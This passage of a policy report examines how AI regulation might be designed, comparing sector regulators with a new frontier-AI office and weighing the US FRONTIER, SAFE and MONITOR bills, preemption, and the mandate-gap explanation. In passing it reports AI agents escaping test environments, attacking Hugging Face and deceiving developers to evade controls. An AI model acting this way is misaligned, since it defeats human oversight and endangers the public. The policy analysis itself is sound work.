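Successful agencies are even harder to count, because the disasters they prevent do not happen. We know what Kelsey prevented only because other countries approved thalidomide. If every country had rejected it, the drug would be obscure, and some people would probably cite its rejection as an example of needless delay. We have no such comparison for the recombinant DNA committee, so we can't tell whether the rules prevented an epidemic or the experiments were never dangerous enough to cause one.

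The lists also omit slow harms. Congress created the EEOC in 1964 after generations of job discrimination, which had no single date or death toll. The agency came after the harm, but the harm was not a disaster in Birkland's sense.

### Before, after or mixed?

In the table, "after" means a disaster preceded any bill for the new body or power. "Before" means no comparable harm had happened. "Mixed" covers cases where a bill was already pending when the disaster happened, or where the harm came from a different use of the technology. The 1852 steamboat law counts as "after" because explosions had continued for 14 years under an earlier law that did not work.

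| Case | Harm or concern | What changed | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | *Moselle*, 151 deaths | Inspections without standards; heavier liability | Mixed |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Reportedly over 700 deaths in eight months | Boiler tests and licenses | After |
| SEC, 1934 | About $74 billion in stock losses | Federal regulator for securities markets | After |
| Drugs, 1938 | Elixir, roughly 100 deaths | Evidence of safety before sale | Mixed |
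| Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Two atomic bombings | State control, then reactor licenses from 1954 | Mixed |
| Federal Aviation Agency, 1958 | Grand Canyon collision, 128 deaths | One agency for civilian and military airspace | After |
| Drugs, 1962 | Thalidomide, about 10,000 children harmed, mostly abroad | Proof that a drug works; active approval | Mixed |
| Recombinant DNA committee, 1974 | Scientists' alarm | Rules for federally funded laboratories | Before |
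| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, 1990 | Moral concern about embryos | Licenses for clinics and research | Before |
| CFPB, 2010 | Financial crisis, nearly $11 trillion in lost wealth | One agency for consumer finance | After |

One regulator in the "before" group is enough to refute the claim that regulators appear *only* after disasters, and there is little dispute that the British authority belongs there. The table can't show how often a disaster is needed, because nine of the ten cases are American and the split of four "after", four "mixed" and two "before" reflects which stories are well known more than how governments behave. Some of the codes are also debatable. The 1946 case could be "after", because the bombings were a catastrophe, or "before", if only power plants count.

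Adding more famous agencies would not fix this. A better study would list dangerous technologies without looking at what became of them, then record which had disasters and which got regulators.

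## Should there be a new AI regulator, or more power for existing ones?

Congress can act before a disaster, but it has to decide which officials should get the power. It could strengthen existing agencies such as the FTC and the FDA, or create a body that regulates only AI. Most recent bills combine the two approaches, leaving lending, hiring and medicine to the agencies that already handle them and putting a new office in charge of frontier models.

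### The case for existing regulators

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, has argued for years that the United States does not need an AI agency. Thierer counts more than 400 federal departments, many of which were already dealing with AI in their own fields before anyone proposed a new agency. NetChoice, a trade group whose members have included Google and Meta, argues that existing law covers most of what people fear from AI and that Congress should look for gaps before it creates anything new.

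The best argument for giving existing regulators more power is that they already know their fields. Software that reads mammograms can flag too many, sending healthy women for biopsies, or too few, letting cancers grow. The FDA knows how to weigh those errors and has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. A bank examiner has no such training but knows what a suspicious loan file looks like. A general AI agency would have to relearn all of this, and a device maker might have to satisfy two regulators that disagreed. Judges have also spent decades interpreting the statutes that existing regulators enforce, while a new agency would spend its first years writing rules and defending them in court.

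Thierer also worries about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States, admitted no new major carriers between 1938 and 1978. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Critics suspected that the company wanted to keep smaller rivals out.

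The airline example is a fair warning, but the board also controlled fares and routes. When Congress ended those controls, it kept the separate agency that certifies aircraft as safe. The warning therefore applies more to a regulator that decides who may compete than to one that checks whether a product is dangerous.

### Britain's trial run

Britain made the sector approach national policy in a March 2023 white paper. The government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and a way to contest decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, but gave them no new legal powers. It rejected a general AI regulator, arguing that one would cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing expert regulators.

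Regulators could start without waiting for Parliament, but they had little money for it. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build their AI skills. By comparison, Sam Altman had said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The government also conceded that month that highly capable general-purpose models might fall into gaps between regulators' remits and eventually need binding rules.

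In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised such rules for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the King's Speech repeated the aim without naming a bill. Ministers then postponed the legislation, reportedly to align with the Trump administration and later to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them, but the government did not adopt it. By early December 2026, Parliament had passed no law on frontier models.

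Ofcom could investigate Grok images shared on X but not their creation in a separate app, which is the kind of gap an AI Authority might have spotted. Britain's experience supports Thierer on ordinary uses of AI. But it counts against relying on existing regulators for frontier models, because the government that designed the policy doubted within a year that it would be enough.

### Why a frontier model has no sector

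Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in May. In April, nobody has used the model to lend money, hire staff or diagnose a patient, so the CFPB, the EEOC and the FDA have nothing to examine. But that month the developer decides whether its safeguards against helping with pathogens are good enough, and the model could escape, as OpenAI's agents did during testing.

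The other main argument for a new body is that few people have the expertise to test whether a model gives useful advice on building a virus or hides what it can do. If ten agencies each tried to hire these people, the agencies would compete with one another as well as with AI companies, and each would then test the same model.

Thierer's side replies that a model does nothing until someone uses it, so the law should punish bad uses rather than regulate the model. This is right for biased lending, because the lender chooses how to use the model and an agency can hold the lender responsible. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because a terrorist will ignore any rule about use, and the developer is the last law-abiding party who could prevent the attack. If humans lose control of a model, there may be no user to punish.

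People therefore disagree about whether to regulate models or their uses partly because they disagree about which harm matters most. Those who worry mainly about discrimination have good reason to prefer existing regulators, while concern about catastrophe is a good reason to want a new one. Dividing the work between old and new regulators can satisfy both groups. If a company sold a frontier model as a diagnostic tool, the FDA would judge its diagnoses, and a frontier office would already have checked whether the model could help make a pathogen.

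### From algorithms to frontier models

Early proposals for an AI regulator covered much more than frontier models. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that lawsuits and criminal law would struggle with software whose behavior even its makers could not predict or explain. He wanted an expert agency that could set standards, require disclosure, and ban the sale of the most dangerous algorithms until it had approved them.

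In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license both general-purpose models like GPT-4 and high-risk uses like facial recognition. It could audit license applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to prevent regulatory capture. But the plan was so broad that it was open to Thierer's objection about duplication, because the body would have needed to understand policing as well as model training.

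In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed a plan that covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, but not loss of control. They left open whether a new agency, an existing department or a coordinating group should be in charge. The bill that followed in the U.S. Congress that December would have had an AI Safety Review Office oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it did not pass. A tougher model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, included hardware monitoring, criminal liability and emergency powers, according to Zvi's *RTFB*.

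Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a plan to collect evidence before designing a permanent regulator. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) describes a Department of Energy testing program that developers would have to comply with before deploying an advanced system. The stated purpose of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) was to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight. Within 360 days, the department would have had to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

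The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has scientists with security clearances and is used to keeping secrets. The Commerce Department already had CAISI, but it also promotes American industry, and combining promotion with regulation caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission. A July 2026 bill would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

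### The Great American AI Act and state law

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have given CAISI a statutory basis, a director and the job of writing voluntary standards, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Trahan's office.

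The draft was stricter than state law in one useful respect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, while California's does for a loss of control. But the draft's definition left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls, which the state laws include.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, got most of the attention. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. The new draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, and only those "specifically regulating the development" of models, so states could still regulate their use. According to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax, the draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training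 data.

Members of both parties opposed even the shorter ban. The Democratic co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the day it appeared, in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

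Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, the strictest state can end up setting policy for people in other states, who can't vote for its legislators. If California required a safeguard that Texas banned, no single model could comply with both laws.

The opposing argument is that a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. More than a dozen groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders in September that federal rules should be a minimum that states could add to. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), also asked for standards set by "the government, not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits. The CFPB's retreat on credit discrimination gives this position some support, because state laws against such discrimination remained in force.

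The burden of overlapping laws depends on what they require. Reporting one incident to the federal government, California and New York is a nuisance, but contradictory orders about how to build a model could be unworkable. California's and New York's frontier laws are very similar and mainly require disclosure, so the overlap is not yet a strong reason to override them.

Seven weeks after the draft, its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would preempt only new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it unusually promising. In a release copied by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced,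 in any jurisdiction". The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Senators were negotiating a different deal, and their September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that in October Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which included a role for federal testing.

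### FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR

By early December the main choices were a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. None would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The table takes details from the July version of FRONTIER when descriptions of the revision omit them.

| | FRONTIER | SAFE | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
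| Who would regulate | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organizations |
| Power to block release | Yes, for dangerous models; by temporary emergency order in July version | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval |
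| Liability | Daily fines in July version | Fines; developers liable for models' unintended actions against others | No details reported |
| State law | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |
| Start | Main rules due within 180 days in July version | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months | No date reported |
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) |

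Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan was still talking to him. The revision has no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the minimum the advocacy groups set in September.

The sponsors of SAFE promise "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Jacobs' office. Their bill would require models to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters for loss of control because a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

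SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research. None of the earlier federal proposals described here included such a limit. The limit would be hard to administer, because officials would have to measure how fast capabilities grow, and researchers do not yet know how to measure those capabilities well.

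The long delay is SAFE's main weakness. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of its measures would take effect in September 2028. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders in the meantime but would have few of the inspectors and standards needed to know when to issue them.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on December 3. In September, he had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and admitted that Congress had failed to regulate social media (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Only MONITOR, of the three, would create a full licensing system, requiring approval for each advanced model. That would put into law something like the informal practice of summer 2026.

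The honest developer in the earlier example would need approval under MONITOR and have to meet a government standard under SAFE. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer could probably release the model unless an outside evaluator or the Commerce secretary decided the danger was imminent.

### What drug-style approval would require

MONITOR's licensing system is the closest of the three to Tutt's idea of an FDA for algorithms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, examined that comparison in its 2024 report *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. The report attributes much of the FDA's influence to its control over market entry. Drug companies need the agency's approval, so they have a strong reason to run good trials and hand over the results.

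A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and usually in animals. With the FDA's permission, it then gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose, to as many as several hundred to see whether it seems to work, and to 300 to 3,000 to measure benefits and side effects. The FDA then typically takes six to ten months to review the results. Companies must keep reporting harms after approval, because some appear only when millions of people take the drug.

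Copying the FDA's drug approval process for AI would take more than a new statute. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, and judges it against that use, but a general-purpose model has no such use. A molecule also stays the same after approval, while developers update their models and connect them to new tools, so regulators would have to decide how large a change requires a fresh review.

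The most serious difficulty is that no trial can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true risk is below about 3/n. A regulator would therefore need about 3,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe to show that the chance of one was below 0.1% per release. Evaluators can instead test for warning signs, such as whether the model helps novices with laboratory work, but they then have to judge how those signs relate to the real danger.

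AI Now also emphasizes that the FDA asks whether a drug works, while AI companies often expect the public to take the benefits for granted. The July version of FRONTIER included a similar test of benefits. The sponsors' *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk".

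A test that only compares average benefits with average harms could permit very large risks. In the earlier illustration, a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster amounted to an expected loss of $10 billion. An evaluator using this test could accept that risk for any model expected to bring $11 billion in benefits. Unlike patients in a drug trial, the people at risk would not have consented, and most of the profits would go to others. A fixed limit on acceptable risk would protect them better, although officials would still struggle to show whether a model met it.

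The comparison with drugs is most useful for deciding who must produce the evidence. The FDA's timetable suits AI poorly, because developers could replace a model before officials finished a ten-month review.

### Can a regulator hire the right people?

Any approval system needs people who can judge the evidence. Regular federal salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, and a leading AI company can pay an experienced researcher several times that. A regulator without enough experts would have to rely on whatever the companies told it.

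Hiring AI experts is difficult for government agencies but possible, at least on a small scale. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Congress has allowed some financial regulators to pay more than ordinary agencies, and it could do the same for an office overseeing frontier AI. Company fees fund nearly half of the FDA's budget, though critics worry that this makes the agency too eager to please those companies.

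FRONTIER and MONITOR would move much of the work to independent organizations, which can set their own salaries. Under the July version of FRONTIER, each of the largest developers would hire its own evaluator from a list licensed by the government. The evaluator could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce secretary. But a company that hires its evaluator can usually replace it, so evaluators have a reason to be lenient. Congress's auditors would have to report each year on whether the evaluators were independent of the AI industry.

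The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of evaluators from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to pass tests before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release. SAFE's embedded evaluators address the point about independence but make recruitment harder.

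The July bill also gave its new regulator very little time. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill created the office in a single line of its definitions and gave it 180 days to write every regulation the bill required. The CFPB, with an established staff, needed about eight months to change one part of Regulation B.

The bill was less vulnerable to regulatory capture than Thierer's argument might suggest. Its heaviest duties applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Established companies would bear those costs, while a small rival would not need to hire an evaluator. But a smaller company with a dangerous model would also escape outside assessment. According to the summary, the new regulator could raise the thresholds, but the summary did not mention a power to lower them.

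### Who can misuse a power to block?

In October 2026 Conner warned that a president could delay a rival's model or give a friend early access. Lawmakers might once have responded by creating an independent commission, as Tutt and the two senators had wanted, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can remove the members of most such commissions at will. Under the July version of FRONTIER, which did not try to create an independent regulator, the Commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary and personally hold the power to suspend a model.

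The bill relied on procedure instead. The secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days after a full written finding, and could renew the 90-day order only with a new finding. Each order had to state its reasons and what the developer could do to end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and then go to court. A developer that defied an order for 90 days could owe $900 million for a single violation, so the secretary would not have to rely on informal pressure.

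The summary also made these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who disliked a developer could not avoid the hearing by using another law for the same purpose. The clause might still allow a letter like Lutnick's, which was based on foreign military intelligence. Anthropic's proposal would also concentrate the power to stop models in the Commerce Department, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

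These safeguards are much better than a secret letter with no end date, but they mainly protect developers from an official who blocks too much, and do little to stop an official from letting a favored company release a dangerous model. A blocked developer can go to court, while a member of the public who fears an epidemic probably lacks standing to sue. The July bill allowed the secretary to issue an emergency order but did not require one, even if an evaluator reported an imminent catastrophe.

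Congress could make that choice harder to hide by requiring the secretary to answer every such report in writing and send the answer to Congress within days. It could also require the secretary to block a model that fails a defined test. Strict tests would sometimes stop a safe model, and officials would need to update them often, but a president would find it harder to make exceptions for friends.

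## How well does the mandate gap explain who acted?

The sponsors of the FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR Acts assume that officials will guard against AI catastrophe once a law gives them the job. The actions of agencies and developers up to December 2026 are a partial test of that assumption.

In the strong form of the mandate gap explanation, agencies acted where they had legal power and developers acted where nobody had it. In the weak form, legal power made action more likely but did not guarantee it.

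In the table below, a government body has a mandate if the law lets it compel someone to deal with the harm in question. This standard is looser than the four-part test. Speeches and guidance do not count as action.

| Group | Main cases | What the strong form predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and action | FTC on Rite Aid and false AI claims; EEOC on iTutorGroup; Italy's data protection authority on ChatGPT; state attorneys general on chatbots and children; European Commission's requests to frontier developers | Nearly all agency action |
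| Mandate without action | EEOC on disparate impact since September 2025; CFPB on the unequal effects of credit models; Commerce Department on reports from frontier developers since January 2025 | No cases |
| Action without mandate | Developers' safety frameworks; Seoul commitments; British and American testing of unreleased models; export control letter of June 2026; OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 | Developers only |
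| Neither | Ofcom on images made in the Grok app; US agencies on how developers contained models during tests, before July 2026; companies that promised a safety framework in Seoul and published none | Agencies facing AI catastrophe |

The two middle rows are a problem for the strong form of the mandate-gap explanation. Counting the cases in each row would prove little, because they are only the well-known cases and some could be placed in a different row. For example, someone who treats the export law as a mandate over dangerous models would put the June 2026 letter in the first row.

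Ofcom is the best evidence for the strong form of this explanation, because it was willing to act on Grok's images but stopped where it said its powers ended.

### Developers moved first

The strong form fits the timing well. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Such policies rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", in which the company promises to add certain safeguards or stop if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI adopted a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

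On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before another summit in France in early 2025, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Neither government had the legal power to impose these terms.

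Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, ten months after the French summit. The other eight signatories had not fully kept their promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

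The EU's duties for the largest models began in August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's began in January 2026. Anthropic's policy therefore came 23 months before the first of these laws required anything like it.

But governments were also acting on AI when the developers published their policies. President Biden signed his order on AI about six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, and EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act that December. Most of the twelve companies published only after two governments had given them a deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in February 2025, the month of the French summit.

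The dates of the companies' safety frameworks fit poorly with a 2026 column in The Progressive, which cites the frameworks as proof that industry steps in when government retreats. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) says the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. So about five companies already had one before President Trump took office, and most of the others had promised theirs in Seoul.

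Agencies and developers also didn't divide the work as neatly as the strong form implies. In METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, Cohere and Nvidia included unlawful discrimination, which agencies were already policing. Eleven of the twelve covered biological weapons, but only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed loss of control or misalignment by name, though several others covered related dangers such as models that copy themselves. No US agency had a mandate over either danger, so the mandate gap can't explain why developers paid more attention to biological weapons than to loss of control.

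The frameworks were also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The benchmark is harsh, because nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices, and a poor document does not prove that a company is careless. Still, most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have broken a promise.

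The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53, a law it had endorsed.

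SB 53 also made developers' safety promises harder to drop. Before the law, a developer could rewrite its safety policy as easily as an agency can withdraw guidance, and METR's index lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. California can now seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation.

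### New officials, old statutes

The change of administration in January 2025 is close to a natural experiment, because new officials took over the agencies while Congress did not change the main statutes. The strong form of the mandate-gap explanation predicts that enforcement would stay steady, but the agencies retreated on disparate impact.

The government also became less active on catastrophic risk, though this attracted less notice. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act was in force for most of 2025, but the Commerce Department stopped using it to demand reports from frontier developers. A change in political priorities easily explains why the government did less about discrimination and catastrophe at the same time, whereas a difference in legal power between the two problems does not.

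The experiment is imperfect because a new president changes budgets and staff as well as priorities, and because the CFPB later narrowed its own rule on credit discrimination. It also covers only one reversal in one country.

Politics does not explain everything that followed, either. In June 2026, the administration that had scrapped the reporting duty used an export law to cut off access to two frontier models. The president's party and the export law had not changed in a year, but AI models had become much better at hacking.

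### Comparing countries

If mandates decide who acts, the European Commission should have done more about frontier models than the British government, which had expert testers but no law. The Commission did do more, at least in demanding information. Three weeks after its powers took effect, it was sending developers formal information requests that they could not lawfully ignore.

Britain had to rely on developers' promises. Four developers agreed in 2023 to let its testers examine models before release, but three had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access later improved, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government still had no power to insist on seeing a model,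 require reports of incidents, or stop a release. The MPs also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government's testers disagree about a risk.

When it came to stopping models, however, the US government acted without a mandate over AI catastrophe. It held back Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The Commission had the power to request a recall but had announced none by early December. Its powers were only four months old, so the lack of recalls may reflect its pace more than its willingness.

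China fits the strong form better than any other country here. Its officials had binding power over chatbots' content and used it before the chatbots launched, while their advice on loss of control stayed voluntary. But the Chinese government's interest in political speech probably explains both the law and its enforcement.

Comparisons between countries have a further weakness, because the same few companies sell to all of them. If OpenAI improves its safeguards to satisfy EU regulators, people in London and Chicago benefit too. Comparing how safe the models are in each country will therefore understate the effect of the law.

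### Rival explanations

Officials may act where they can see victims and where organized groups speak for them, whatever their statutes cover, but this seems to be true only of officials who already care about the harm. It would explain why officials did so much about children and chatbots, even though the federal children's privacy law does not protect teenagers. Devlin-Brown and colleagues describe the same pattern in the older field of social media, where 42 state attorneys general sued platforms under laws that had nothing to do with social media. The pattern also predicts little action on catastrophe, which has no victims yet. The EEOC is an exception, because it closed rejected job applicants' disparate impact charges even though the applicants are real people and civil rights groups are well organized.

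Developers also know the most about their models and control access to them. If expertise decides who acts, developers should design the safeguards even after a legislature passes a law, and under SB 53 they do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on frontier companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and gives public bodies the job of checking. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports starting with this kind of required transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Expertise is a good explanation of who writes the safeguards but a poor one of the EEOC's retreat, since the agency still knew how to analyze a hiring test.

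A developer might also act to protect its sales and reputation. If so, we would expect it to promise more when the public is frightened and less when safety becomes expensive. Developers have done both. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear reason, and that several measured their risks relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, amid growing public fear of AI, it confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A company can sincerely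 want a safeguard and also want customers to know about it, so these motives don't require bad faith.

If enforcement depends on the politics of whoever appoints the regulators, it should change after elections and stay steadier where a government cannot easily dismiss officials. The American reversal in 2025 and the continued work of Europe's data protection authorities both fit this explanation very well. Enforcement on fraud and child safety fits it less well. The FTC kept suing companies over false claims about AI after its leadership changed, and both Republican and Democratic attorneys general sued AI companies. Appointments therefore seem to matter most for harms on which the parties disagree, such as disparate impact.

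### Why did nobody write the mandate?

All of these tests treat the mandate as a cause, but it may also be a result. If legislators don't take a danger seriously, or powerful companies oppose a law on it, the legislature won't write a mandate, and officials will probably do little about the danger either. The missing law and the missing action would then have the same cause, and passing a law would change less than its supporters hope.

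There is good evidence that companies influenced which mandates exist. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The next year, California legislators gave up some of SB 53's safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private AI regulator. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

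The companies were divided, however. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted to build the oversight system with the government. The White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved. They then planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would operate "without government oversight" and might open by early 2027. In this case, consistent with the strong form, the lack of a public mandate pushed developers to act, but opposition from other companies had helped prevent one.

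*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies modeled their plan on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC supervises FINRA. Meta was not expected to be among the first companies the new authority would assess.

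The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argued in their 1999 book *Delegating Powers* that members of Congress weigh the effort of working out a policy themselves against the risk that an agency will do something they dislike. They therefore delegate more on technical subjects, and less when they distrust the president. Frontier AI is highly technical, and Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House in 2025 and 2026. The theory therefore predicts that Congress would give an agency broad power over AI, but Congress passed no such law.

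The theory is better at explaining what a law contains than whether it passes. For example, the July version of the FRONTIER Act includes time limits, written findings and hearings, as one would expect from legislators who want an agency to act but do not fully trust the people in charge of it.

In the 1980 collection *The Politics of Regulation*, James Q. Wilson gave a better account of why some laws never pass. If a few companies would bear the costs of a law and each member of the public would gain a little, the companies organize and the public mostly doesn't, so the law usually needs a scandal or a determined advocate to pass. Frontier AI regulation fits this description, since about five developers would bear the costs and the beneficiaries would be everyone who might otherwise die in an epidemic. The benefit to each person could be enormous if the law worked, but it is uncertain and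 nobody would notice receiving it.

Congress also likes to wait for complaints. In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared "police patrols", in which members of Congress themselves look for problems in agencies' work, with "fire alarms", in which citizens and interest groups bring problems to them. They argued that members prefer fire alarms because these take less time and let members earn credit for helping. The article was about supervising agencies, but the same reasoning applies to the harms that agencies regulate. A rejected borrower or a worried parent can raise the alarm, but nobody can complain about a catastrophe that has not happened, and afterward it would be too late to prevent it.

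Near misses can raise the alarm too. In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, California officials recommended mandatory safety standards, a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom, who had vetoed the stricter bill two years earlier, now supported going well beyond SB 53. He held the same office both times and changed position because the danger had become easier to see. This supports a common cause, since the incidents that created demand for a mandate also led the attorney general to investigate and sue under older laws.

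Legislators also sometimes require what companies already do. Companies published the first frameworks before California required large developers to publish one. So mandates and action sometimes agree because the action came first.

Old statutes avoid much of this difficulty. Congress did not write Title VII with AI in mind, and EU lawmakers did not write the GDPR for chatbots, so the politics of AI cannot explain why those mandates exist. Agencies applied both to AI within a few years of its spread. Commerce's export powers were likewise not written for AI, and officials used them to address catastrophic risk when a model frightened them. Legal power that happened to be available made a difference, but only when someone in charge wanted to use it.

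### The cases that count most

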